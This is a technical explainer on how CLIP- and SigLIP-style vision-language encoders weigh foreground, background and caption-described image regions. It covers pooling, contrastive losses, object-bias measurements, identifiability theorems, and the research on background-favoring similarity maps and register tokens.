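# Which image regions vision-language encoders attend to, and why

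## How an image-text encoder reads an image, and what "attending" can mean

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get similar vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Google DeepMind followed with SigLIP in 2023 and SigLIP 2 in 2025. People use these encoders to sort photographs into categories and to find pictures that match a typed phrase. Many chatbots that accept images also contain one. *CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes the usual design, in which CLIP or SigLIP turns the picture into a sequence of vectors and a further layer converts them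 into a form the language model can use.

For search and classification, an image-text encoder compresses the whole image into a single vector, losing much of its content. Researchers disagree about whether the vector keeps the things that captions name, stretches of background, or whatever is large and in the middle. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Papers use at least four different calculations to conclude that an encoder "attends to" a region, and the same region can score high on one and low on another.

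### From pixels to patch tokens

Most of these encoders process images with a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by carrying over the transformer from language processing with as few changes as they could manage. The network first cuts the image into equal squares called patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. A larger CLIP model with 14-pixel patches and 336-pixel images works with 576. (Names such as ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 state the size of the model, Base or Large, and then the patch width.)

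A color patch of 16 by 16 pixels is 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a patch token, a vector for that patch that the network updates layer by layer. The network also adds a learned position vector to each token, with one vector for each slot in the grid. Before training, these vectors contain no information about the layout, such as the fact that slot 15 lies directly below slot 1 in a grid 14 patches wide. The network learns the layout from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighboring slots had similar position vectors, as did slots in the same row or column.

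The tokens then exchange information through self-attention. From each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors produced by three learned linear maps. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should take from the second. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and writing d for the length of a query, the whole step is

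A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any row of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. Each token's output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that token's row of shares. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel (12 in the Base model), then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. Both steps add their result to the existing token instead of replacing it. The Base model has 12 layers and the Large model has 24.

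Because of this mixing, a patch token that starts as a description of one square can take in information from others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, and the distance grew with depth. By the last layer, a token that began as a patch of empty sky may hold information about the kite elsewhere in the image, so a token's place in the grid is only weak evidence of what it now contains.

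### From many tokens to one vector

The encoder still has to get from 196 or 576 tokens to one vector, a step called pooling. CLIP's vision transformers use a summary token, written [CLS] in papers. It is an extra learned token that corresponds to no part of the image and travels through all the layers with the patch tokens. At each layer it collects a weighted sum of values, which Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TextRegion*, write out as

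y = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N,

where v₀ is the summary token's own value, v₁ to v_N are the values of the patches, and the α are the summary token's attention weights. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the summary token into the image vector. CLIP makes no use of the final patch tokens at all when it compares an image with a caption. They have done their work by then, having supplied the values that the summary token collected.

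Xiao and colleagues showed how much depends on the weights in this sum. They left CLIP's learned parameters unchanged but replaced these weights at the last layer with a mask that let only the patches in one region contribute. They could match the resulting region vector against text like an ordinary image vector. The values at that layer evidently carry plenty of information about each region that can be matched to language, and the learned weights determine how much of it reaches the whole-image vector.

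SigLIP uses attention pooling instead of a summary token. After the last layer, a single learned query, called a probe, scores every patch token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum passes through a small feed-forward network to become the image vector. CLIP's summary token takes part in every layer, so information can pass between it and the patch tokens in both directions, while SigLIP's probe attends to the patches only once, at the end. Because of this difference, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) had to rework each of the several explanation methods they adapted from CLIP to SigLIP 2 in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Some other vision transformers average the patch tokens, which gives every patch the same weight, so only the content of the tokens can make one region count for more than another.

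### What contrastive training rewards

Contrastive training works on batches of image-caption pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. The encoder computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every caption vector in the batch (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles), and training raises it for true pairs relative to false ones. For image i, with s(i, j) as its cosine with caption j, the loss is

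−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ].

The fraction is the probability the encoder gives to the correct caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect this probability. A second term does the same for each caption across all images, and the full loss averages the two terms.

Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.05. One image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. Dividing the cosines by the temperature gives 6 and 4, so the correct caption has probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. Training can lower the loss by raising the first cosine or lowering the second.

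If all 32,767 wrong captions in a full batch had a cosine of 0.20, the same image would give its own caption a probability of only about 0.0002, for a loss of 8.4. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07 and with a floor of 0.01. At the floor, the same cosines would give a probability of 0.40. Small cosine gaps can therefore decide which caption scores highest, so when a study reports that covering a region changed a similarity by a few hundredths, that change may matter.

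*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) changed the loss for SigLIP. The new loss treats each possible pairing as a separate yes-or-no classification, with the probability of a match equal to 1/(1 + exp(−(ts + b))), where s is the cosine and t and b are learned numbers. The probabilities no longer have to sum to 1 across captions. Because nearly all pairings in a batch are mismatches, b starts at −10, which gives almost every pairing a low probability of matching at the start of training.

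Both losses use only the pooled image vector and the vector for the whole caption, so neither formula refers to image regions. Suppose a photo shows a dog on a beach and its caption mentions the dog. The loss falls by the same amount whether information about the dog reaches the image vector from the dog's own patches or from patches of sand that have absorbed it. Training corrects the patches only indirectly, through the pooling step. Lee and Choi approximate the correction to each patch as proportional to the summary token's attention weight on it. Their approximation omits the patch's influence on the weights themselves, but it suggests that training does little to align a patch with the caption if the patch has little weight, whatever it depicts.

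SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It keeps the sigmoid loss but adds others that involve parts of the image. During training, a text decoder reads the patch tokens before pooling and has to write captions, give the box coordinates of a region that a phrase describes, and describe the region inside a given box. An automatic detector supplies the boxes. In the last fifth of training, the procedure also hides half of the patches at a time, and the encoder must reproduce their features. So an explanation that rests on CLIP never having seen a labeled region may not apply to SigLIP 2.

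Once trained, an encoder can classify images without further examples, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and computes one text vector per class. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images, and the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. Captions on the web are seldom a single word, and using the sentence instead of the bare class name raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 points. Research on focus relies heavily on zero-shot classification because it is easy to cover or move something in the image and check whether the label changes. A correct label on an unaltered image is much less informative,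 since the evidence could have come from anywhere in the image.

### Foreground, background and described content

The foreground of an image is the pixels of its main labeled object or objects, and the background is all the other pixels. Both depend on who labeled the image and how. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) uses the rectangular boxes that come with ImageNet. Lee and Choi use outlines, and count a patch as part of the object if more than half of it lies inside the outline. A box around a bicycle also includes a good deal of road, so using boxes means counting some background as foreground.

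Described content is whatever the caption names, which can be an object, a scene or printed words, and it is distinct from the foreground. For example, a photograph of a fishing boat moored in mist might have the caption "Foggy morning in the harbor." An annotator asked to label objects would outline the boat, which makes the boat the foreground. The caption leaves out the boat and names the fog and the harbor, which are background pixels. An encoder whose vector reflects gray water and haze has therefore kept the described content. A test that counts attention on the labeled object would record this as a failure, even though the haze helps pick out the right caption from the batch.

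Such captions are not unusual. Radford and colleagues note that the text found alongside web images includes related comments as well as descriptions. CLIP learned from this text to read printed words and recognize where photographs were taken, and neither skill depends on finding the main object. In many other photographs, the caption does name the main object, so the foreground is also what the caption describes. Researchers cannot use these photographs to distinguish an encoder that favors objects from one that favors whatever people write about.

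### Four calculations that papers call attention

The most literal meaning of "attending" is the attention weight itself. The researcher takes the summary token's attention weights in the last layer, usually averages them over the heads, and lays them out over the patch grid. For SigLIP, the researcher uses the probe's weights instead. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this method on CLIP in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, comparing the summary token's weights with those of other tokens. An attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Lee and Choi account for this in one of their scores by multiplying each weight by its value vector and taking the length of the result. The weights can also be hard to read as a picture because most of them are close to zero in CLIP. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025)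 give this sparseness as a reason for building a different kind of map in *Grad-ECLIP*.

A similarity map shows how similar each patch token is to some other vector. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the text vector, so its map changes with the phrase. Shi and colleagues use the summary token instead and call the result a patch score, which involves no text. Li and colleagues stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, as is common. A stretched map has a bright spot even when all the patches were about equally similar. In CLIP, the encoder discards the final patch tokens, so a map made from them describes vectors that were never compared with a caption during training. One variant avoids this problem by putting each patch's value through the same steps as the summary token, as if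 that patch had received all the attention. Baniecki and colleagues built a version of it for SigLIP 2.

Gradient-based attribution maps start from the matching score for one image and one text. They combine the features at each patch with gradients, which are the rates at which the score would change if features inside the network changed slightly. For each patch, Zhao and colleagues' Grad-ECLIP multiplies a measure of how much the patch's features matter to the score by a measure of how strongly the summary token's query matches the patch's key, then sets negative results to zero. An older method multiplies gradients by attention weights and accumulates the products over the layers. Because the score depends on the text, "boat" and "fog" can produce different maps of the same harbor. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, so they may not predict how the score would change if a whole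 object were deleted.

A masking test removes a region of the image and measures how much the encoder's output changes, either as a drop in similarity to a text or as a loss of classification accuracy. Shi and colleagues mask patches in the input image and classify it again, but images like this were rare in the encoder's training data. *Concept Regions Matter*, a 2025 paper, leaves the pixels unchanged. It groups similar patch tokens into clusters and blocks the summary token from taking information from one cluster at any layer. That cluster's importance is the similarity score for the whole image minus the score without the cluster.

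Even a large drop in score has to be compared with the drops for other classes. Removing the water from the harbor photograph might lower the score for "boat" but lower the score for "ship" even more, in which case the water is hardly specific evidence for a boat. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) checks for this by dividing each image into eight regions, finding the one whose removal lowers the target's score most, and testing whether removing it lowers any competing class's score even more. Averaging over the competing classes can hide a single class whose score drops more than the target's.

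The masking test measures the effect of removing part of the image, while the other three methods use quantities computed as the encoder processes the full image. The methods can highlight different regions of the same image, so proponents of rival accounts can each cite heat maps that support their view.

### Three views of where the focus comes from

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) develops the view that captions determine what the encoder focuses on. On this view, a caption conveys only a small part of what its image contains, so training teaches the encoder to keep the things captions usually mention. Shi and colleagues argue that background patches carry the summary of the image, because a transformer can lower its loss most easily by spreading the meaning of the whole image across the many background tokens. Chew and colleagues supply much of the evidence for a third view, that size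 and position determine the focus. On this view, the image vector favors large objects near the center, and pooling loses much of what lies toward the edges.

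## The view that captions teach the encoder to keep what they describe

A caption leaves out most of what its image shows. "Foggy morning in the harbor" omits the number of boats and the color of their hulls, though the photograph shows both. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues call this mismatch information imbalance and use it to explain what image vectors contain. Training rewards the image encoder for matching a caption it can't see, so the encoder does best by keeping what captions usually mention, which for ordinary captions is mostly objects.

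### One image vector for many possible captions

A photograph of a wet dog on a beach could appear online with the caption "my dog," "a wet dog" or "Sunday by the sea." Each caption has a different text vector, but the image encoder receives only pixels and gives the photograph the same vector every time. Its best output is therefore a compromise among the vectors of the captions that such photographs tend to get. The text encoder's task is easier because most of what a caption mentions is visible in the image, so it can encode the whole caption with little risk of a mismatch.

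A small example shows where the compromise falls. Let one axis stand for the object and another, at right angles to it, for an attribute such as wetness. Suppose 80% of captions mention only the object, so their vectors are (1, 0). The other 20% mention both, and their vectors point halfway between the axes, at (0.707, 0.707). If the image vector v has length 1, its expected cosine with the caption is

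0.8 v·(1, 0) + 0.2 v·(0.707, 0.707) = v·(0.941, 0.141).

The expected cosine is largest, at 0.952, when v points the same way as (0.941, 0.141), about 8.5 degrees from the object axis. An image vector that ignored the attribute would still reach 0.941, while one that described the photograph fully, giving object and attribute equal weight, would reach only 0.766. The attribute keeps a small share of the best vector, as Schrodi and colleagues predict for anything that captions mention only occasionally.

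With more captions, the best image vector still points along the average of the caption vectors. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make that average an explicit training target in *Text as Partial Constraint*. Before training, they tested existing CLIP-type encoders on images with several captions each. The more an image's caption vectors differed, the more the image's rank in the search results depended on which caption was used as the query. We would expect this if a single image vector has to match all the captions.

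But the example leaves out the mismatched captions in the batch. If forty of them are about dogs, the object axis does little to separate the right caption from the rest, and wetness may help a lot. In such a batch, the full loss can give the attribute more weight than 8.5 degrees suggests.

Web captions are also short. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* found that single-sentence captions dominate the training sets, and that CLIP's text encoders make poor use of the later words in longer captions.

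*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) added one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences (about 47 tokens on average) of detailed captions. Retrieval got worse for every model, although the captions had lost no information. A detail at the end of a long caption may therefore have little effect in training, and longer captions alone may not remove the imbalance.

### Measuring a bias toward objects

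The early evidence for an object bias was that these encoders recognize objects better than attributes. On MIT-States, a set of photographs labeled with an object and an adjective, a Base-size CLIP model picks the right object out of 245 for 44.7% of the images, but the right adjective out of 115 for only 18.7%. For a SigLIP model of the same size, the figures are 50.2% and 21.8%. But adjectives may be harder to get right, since several can fit the same image and the test accepts only one.

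Schrodi and colleagues therefore defined a measure that involves no class names, the Matching Object Attribute Distance, or MOAD. For an object o, let sim⁺(o) be the average cosine between the vectors of different images that show o, and sim⁻(o) the average cosine between images that show o and images that don't. With the same quantities for each attribute a,

MOAD = ½ · mean over objects of [sim⁺(o) − sim⁻(o)] − ½ · mean over attributes of [sim⁺(a) − sim⁻(a)].

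A positive value means sharing an object brings two image vectors closer together than sharing an attribute does. Zero means no bias, and a negative value means a bias toward attributes.

Photographs of dogs and cats, wet or dry, with all four combinations equally common, can illustrate the scale of MOAD. Suppose each object and each attribute has its own axis, and every image vector lies 8.5 degrees from its object axis toward its attribute axis, as in the example above. Two images with the same object but different attributes then have a cosine of 0.978, and two with the same attribute but different objects have a cosine of 0.022. The object term is 0.978 and the attribute term is 0.022, so MOAD is 0.478. An encoder that ignored attributes would score 0.5.

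Schrodi and colleagues surveyed 98 pretrained models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and most had a positive MOAD.

Models trained on more than 140 million pairs were less biased than models trained on fewer. This does not obviously follow from information imbalance, because a larger collection of web captions need not contain fuller captions. The survey also showed no clear link between MOAD and accuracy on attributes. Models that were good at objects tended to be good at attributes too, so Schrodi and colleagues concluded that lowering the bias would not by itself improve attribute recognition. MOAD measures how much of the similarity between images comes from their objects, and an encoder can score high on it and still keep enough attribute information to be useful.

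### What happens when the captions change

Schrodi and colleagues found that attribute words outnumber object words in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web images with captions, so the bias toward objects can't be explained by captions containing more object words. They propose that the bias depends instead on how likely a caption is to mention something that is in the image, and they call the resulting preference a caption presence bias. Suppose every caption names the one object in its image and two of the object's five visible attributes. Attribute words are then twice as common as object words, but the object is certain to appear in the caption, while each attribute has only a 40% chance. The same reasoning applies to words printed in the image when captions repeat them.

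A second count supports the same conclusion. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, searched the captions of LAION-400M for 146 concepts. A typical color appeared in 2.16% of captions and a typical everyday object, such as a chair or a bottle, in 1.63%. Encoders trained on those captions did better on frequently mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, than on rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions and character traits. But the researchers acknowledge that "nervous" is also harder to see than "giraffe." The hypothesis depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image contains it. Neither count measures this, because neither identifies the images that contain, for example, a chair that the caption leaves out.

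To control that chance, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits that vary in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and color. Each caption is a string of words such as "5-large-yellow." They trained small CLIP models from scratch on these pairs, using a six-layer vision transformer as the image encoder.

One experiment compared five models that had the same network and were trained on the same images. Each model's captions always mentioned one property, which differed from model to model, and added one other property at random each time. The bias was measured with MOAD, adapted to the property in question. Each model's image vectors were biased toward the property its captions always mentioned. Since only the captions varied, they must account for the difference. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, which fits the argument, since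 only the image encoder has to guess which properties the caption mentions.

Another experiment directly tested the effect of word frequency. The caption always named the digit, and the researchers varied how often it named the other properties. The percentages below are derived from the word frequencies they report.

| Captions | Chance of naming the swelling | Chance of naming the color | MOAD with vectors of 12, 15 and 18 numbers |
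|---|---|---|---|
| Every word equally common | 20% | 70% | 0.41, 0.40, 0.34 |
| Attribute words more common | 47% | 80% | 0.34, 0.25, 0.31 |
| Attribute words more common still | 73% | 90% | 0.29, 0.30, 0.29 |
| Every property always named | 100% | 100% | 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 |

The models favored the digit even where each attribute word was more common than each digit word, so raw frequency cannot be the main cause. The bias shrank as captions became more complete, but MOAD was still between 0.14 and 0.22 when every caption named every property. This may be because the digit has ten values and swelling has only two, which makes the digit more useful for telling captions in a batch apart. If so, part of the object bias comes from how well objects distinguish images, regardless of what captions leave out.

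The researchers also raised the number of attributes per caption from one to five, while keeping the digit in every caption. MOAD fell and classification accuracy rose. The modality gap, which is the separation between image and text vectors in the shared space, also narrowed.

The evidence from natural captions is weaker. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images. One model saw full captions, one saw the first or second half of each caption, chosen at random, and one saw a random contiguous quarter. They measured the modality gap, the loss, the learned temperature and retrieval accuracy. Fuller captions gave a smaller gap, and the full-caption model retrieved better than the half-caption model even though their final losses were very similar. The paper reports no MOAD for these runs, so they are not direct evidence about object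 bias. It is also unclear whether MOAD would have risen with shorter captions, because a random quarter of "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" can lose the dog as easily as the color, whereas the digit experiments always kept the digit.

The CC12M runs do support the link between imbalance and the modality gap. When captions are unpredictable, the encoder can raise the similarity of true pairs only so far. It can still lower the loss by pushing mismatched pairs apart, which moves images as a group away from texts. In a cleaner test, the researchers replaced the text encoder with a second copy of the image encoder and trained the two on pairs of images. With identical images, the final gap was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they cropped the second image half of the time, so that it held less information than the first, the final gap was 0.149. A gap of this kind reflects the encoder's uncertainty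 about the paired input, but it does not show which part of the image the encoder favors.

### What the theorems prove

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul et al., 2023) proves a general version of the claim that training keeps what image and text share. In the paper's model, hidden variables generate each image-text pair. The content c is identical in image and text. The style s affects both but can change in the text, where it is written s̃, as when a caption calls an olive teapot brown. The variable m₁, such as camera angle, affects only the image, and m₂, such as choice of phrase, affects only the text. The image is x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and the text is x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂).

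The theorem assumes that f₁ and f₂ are smooth and invertible, so that an image determines its hidden variables exactly. The hidden variables must be continuous, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. Finally, the encoders g₁ and g₂ must output exactly as many numbers, each between 0 and 1, as there are content variables. In place of the usual contrastive loss, the theorem uses an idealized version for very large batches:

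E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½[H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))].

Here E is the average over matched pairs, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the vectors spread out evenly. According to the theorem, any smooth encoders that minimize this loss satisfy g₁(x₁) = h₁(c) and g₂(x₂) = h₂(c), where h₁ and h₂ are invertible functions, so the image vector contains all the content and nothing else.

The reasoning is similar to the wet-dog example. When the loss is at its minimum, the image vector and the text vector agree for every possible pair. The text doesn't reflect the camera angle, so if the image vector varied with it, the two vectors would sometimes disagree. The same is true of any other style variable that might have changed. The image vector can therefore depend only on the content. The encoder can't discard any of that content, because the vectors would then bunch together, which the entropy term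 penalizes.

In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues tried to predict each hidden variable from the learned vectors, scoring the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. Content scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in every setting, and variables specific to one modality scored 0. Style scored 0 when all the content and style variables were independent of one another, 0.56 when there were correlations within the content and within the style, and up to 0.89 when the content partly determined the style.

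They then rendered scenes of a colored object, such as a cow or a teapot, lit by a spotlight in front of a colored background. The text always gave the object's shape and position, gave its color only roughly, and never mentioned the background color, the object's rotation or the spotlight's position. An image vector of three or four numbers kept shape and position. Whatever its length, the vector mostly lost the three unmentioned factors, including background color, even though that affects every background pixel.

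Two results departed from the theorem. Object color survived when the vector was large enough to hold it, even though the text gave it unreliably. The text vector also kept enough information about phrasing to identify which of five phrasings the text used with 48–80% accuracy, although nothing in the image corresponds to phrasing. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being a discrete variable, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. CLIP's vectors hold hundreds of numbers, so the object color result probably describes CLIP better than the strict theorem does. Factors that captions mention only some of the time can stay in the vector but take up a smaller share of it.

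Cai and colleagues extended the theory to captions that omit or distort things. Let s be all the variables that a caption could describe, I_θ the set it does describe, and I_ρ the part of that set that it sometimes gets wrong. In their example, the image shows a large black cat and the caption is "A cat that is red color." The caption omits the size and distorts the color, so only the shape gets through intact. Write R for the variables in I_θ but not in I_ρ. Under assumptions close to those of the earlier theorem, and with the same idealized loss, the best encoders satisfy

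f_x(x) = h(s_R) and f_t(t) = h(s_R), with det J_h(s_R) ≠ 0,

almost surely, where J_h is the matrix of h's derivatives. The image vector depends only on what captions report reliably, and for almost every image, a small change in any of those variables changes the vector.

This recovery is only local. An earlier version of the paper claimed that h was invertible everywhere, as does related work, including the theorem by Daunhawer and colleagues. The current version gives a counterexample with two described variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while giving the same vector to an image whose second variable is 0.2 and another whose second variable is 0.7. Invertibility everywhere therefore needs further conditions, but variables that captions omit or distort still drop out without them. Cai and colleagues also point out that the idealized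 loss and the practical contrastive loss may have different minima, so experiments are needed to establish how real encoders behave.

A variable can drop out in this sense and still be predictable from the image vector. In a simulation with ten variables, the captions omitted two and distorted two. When the variables were independent, predicting those four from the image vector gave R² scores of at most 0.01, compared with 0.95–0.99 for the other six. When the variables were correlated, the scores for the same four rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, because they could be inferred from the variables the captions described.

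The pattern held for images. MPI3D-Complex contains 460,800 real photographs of objects in which factors such as color, shape and background color vary independently. Factors that the captions reported reliably were easy to predict from the image vector, and factors that they omitted or scrambled were hard to predict. This was as true of background color as of the other factors. Cai and colleagues also used rendered scenes with factors that influence one another. When captions gave only the shape, only the shape was predictable. Adding the object's horizontal position made its color partly predictable too, because position influenced color in those scenes. Describing the spotlight's position likewise made the background color easier to predict. Captions can therefore bring information about the background into the vector without mentioning the background.

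The theorem by Cai and colleagues assumes that captions always omit the same variables, but web captions vary in what they omit. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) partly covers this case. For concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such as "dalmatian" under "dog," it bounds how far uneven or partly missing captions can shift a concept's average caption vector. If the shift is small, the structure carries over between images and text. In the paper's experiments, shuffling which images were paired with each caption made the shift too large for the bounds to apply, and the structure did not carry over.

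### From a described factor to a region of the image

These experiments and theorems are about factors such as object and color, which are not sets of pixels. An encoder could recognize the boat in the harbor photograph from its hull, its reflection, or the surrounding quay and water, where boats are common. Neither the loss nor the theorems distinguish these strategies, because the theorems treat the image as a whole and specify only which factors the vector depends on.

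MOAD has the same limitation. If most photographs of boats also show water, their vectors may be similar because of the water, and MOAD will count this as a bias toward objects. The digit images contain no such scenery, so they are better evidence for the role of captions but less informative about ordinary photographs.

A factor can be linked to a region when it is visible only there. If the background color shows only in the background pixels, an encoder whose vector changes with that color must be using those pixels. If the vector does not depend on the color, repainting the background will leave it unchanged. The results on background color show that the encoders used the color of that region when captions reported it and largely discarded it otherwise. An encoder that discards the color may still need the background pixels for another purpose, such as finding the outline of the object.

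Few factors in photographs affect only one region. Fog affects the sky, the water and the boat, and a colored spotlight tints whatever it falls on. For such images, we have to link a region to the vector by changing the region and measuring how the vector changes. If the caption view is right, removing what captions describe will change the vector more than removing something else. People tend to describe what is large and central, so the comparison is fair only if the two regions are about the same size and distance from the center. Training on the same images with different captions, then checking whether the influential region also changes, would give stronger evidence.

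The caption view makes no such prediction about attention weights or similarity maps. Because patch tokens exchange information before pooling, removing the hull from the image could destroy the information about the boat even if a map of the last layer highlighted the water. The theorems describe only the final vector and are compatible with any arrangement of the tokens behind it, so an encoder could keep exactly what captions describe and store much of it in background tokens. The experiments do not settle the matter either, because the encoders for CC12M, MPI3D-Complex and the rendered scenes were convolutional networks, which have no patch tokens of this kind, and the digit experiments used a transformer but measured only its output vectors.

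## The view that background patches carry the image summary

Several research groups think that CLIP stores much of its information about an image in background patches, such as those showing only sky or grass. They base this claim on CLIP's patch tokens and attention weights, not on its output vector. The first sign was a set of heat maps that seemed to be inverted.

### Similarity maps that favor the background

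Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, mapped which patches made CLIP match an image with a text. They applied the summary token's last linear map to the final patch tokens and compared each result with the text vector. The background tended to score higher than the object named in the text, such as a dog, though we would expect the patches on the object to score highest. This happened in CLIP's vision transformers and also in its ResNets, which are built from convolutions that combine each position only with its neighbors.

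In 2023, Li and colleagues measured the reversal. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average value outside the named object from the average value on it. Scores could range from −100%, for a map bright only outside the object, to 100%, for a map bright only on it. They tested three vision transformers and two ResNets on four sets of photographs with pixel-level labels. All 20 scores were negative, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

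Lee and Choi also found the reversal outside OpenAI's models, in SigLIP and in MetaCLIP, which follows CLIP's recipe with more and better data. In a SigLIP model with 729 patches, the patches on the object a phrase referred to mostly ranked near last in similarity to the phrase.

One repair Li and colleagues tried in 2022 was to subtract each map value from 1. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, this raised the overlap between map and object (their shared area divided by their combined area) from 17.4% to 37.4% for a Base-size CLIP model. Inverting a random map would not help, so CLIP's patch tokens must contain a good deal of information about where the object is.

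### Two explanations: pooling and attention

Li and colleagues first suspected that CLIP's image encoder was too weak to separate objects from their surroundings. They replaced it with DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions or labels, whose attention outlines objects much better. The similarity maps still favored the background.

They then froze CLIP's parameters and trained a new pair of final linear layers with different kinds of pooling. The maps stayed reversed with CLIP's attention pooling and with a plain average, but not with max pooling, which takes the largest value across patches for each number in the vector.

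A small example shows how averaging could cause the trouble. Suppose one number in the patch tokens is 8 on a dog and 3, 1 and 0 on three patches of lawn. The average is 3, the same as one lawn patch, so training that matches the average to "dog" favors a value found on the lawn. The maximum is 8, the dog's value. To check for this in CLIP, Li and colleagues matched each number in the pooled vector to the patch with the closest value. Under max pooling these patches clustered in a few places, while under averaging they scattered and many crossed between object and background. The researchers called this semantic shift. They could not say why CLIP was more sensitive to pooling than encoders trained on images alone.

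By 2023, Li and colleagues blamed self-attention instead. Separate learned maps produce the queries and keys, and nothing in contrastive training requires two patches with a high attention score to belong to the same object. Li and colleagues took the patch most similar to the text and found that, for most images, only a small share of its attention in the last layer went to the foreground.

Their repair, CLIP Surgery, needs no training. It replaces the queries and keys with values, so that

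A = softmax(s·VVᵀ), output = AV,

where s is a scaling factor. Each patch now gathers information from patches whose values resemble its own, starting with itself. On PASCAL Context, another labeled set of photographs, changing only the last layer in this way raised the Base model's score from −16.7% to 29.1%.

Changing several layers at once made the network unstable, and the score fell to −7.7%. Li and colleagues solved this by adding a second path, starting at the seventh layer, that sums the outputs of the altered attention and skips the feed-forward networks. They had found that feed-forward networks often moved the summary token away from the correct text. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the correct text, lower than the average for wrong labels.

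The final step removes bright spots unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues noticed that an empty text produced nearly the same spots as a class name, so they subtracted what the maps for different classes had in common. The complete method reached 34.3% on PASCAL Context. On VOC 2012, it raised the Base model's overlap with objects from 17.4% to 55.8%.

Because changing the last attention layer is enough to make the map highlight the object instead of the background, the values on the object must already match the object's name quite well. The learned attention then mixes in content from elsewhere. However, CLIP Surgery still produces the image vector through the original path, so its maps describe a calculation that CLIP does not use to match images with captions. They show that information about the object is available at its position, but not how much of it reaches the image vector from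 there.

### High-norm tokens and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced bright spots in attention maps to high-norm patch tokens, whose vectors are much longer than the rest. These tokens appeared mainly in background areas with little information, such as a uniform wall. They proposed that the network reuses these tokens for internal computation. A patch of blank wall closely resembles its neighbors, so the network can overwrite its token without losing much information.

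They solved this by adding a few registers to the input during training. A register is a learned token that takes part in attention like any other token but corresponds to no part of the image. With registers, the networks stopped producing high-norm patch tokens, and their attention maps became smoother.

If high-norm tokens hold a summary of the image, one of them should be enough to classify the image. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' test of this on more encoders, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They trained a linear classifier to predict the ImageNet class from a single final token: the summary token, a high-norm patch token, or a randomly chosen ordinary patch token.

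| Encoder | Training | Summary token | High-norm token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, Base | Images and captions | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| DeiT3, Medium | Labels | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| DINOv2, Giant | Images only | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |

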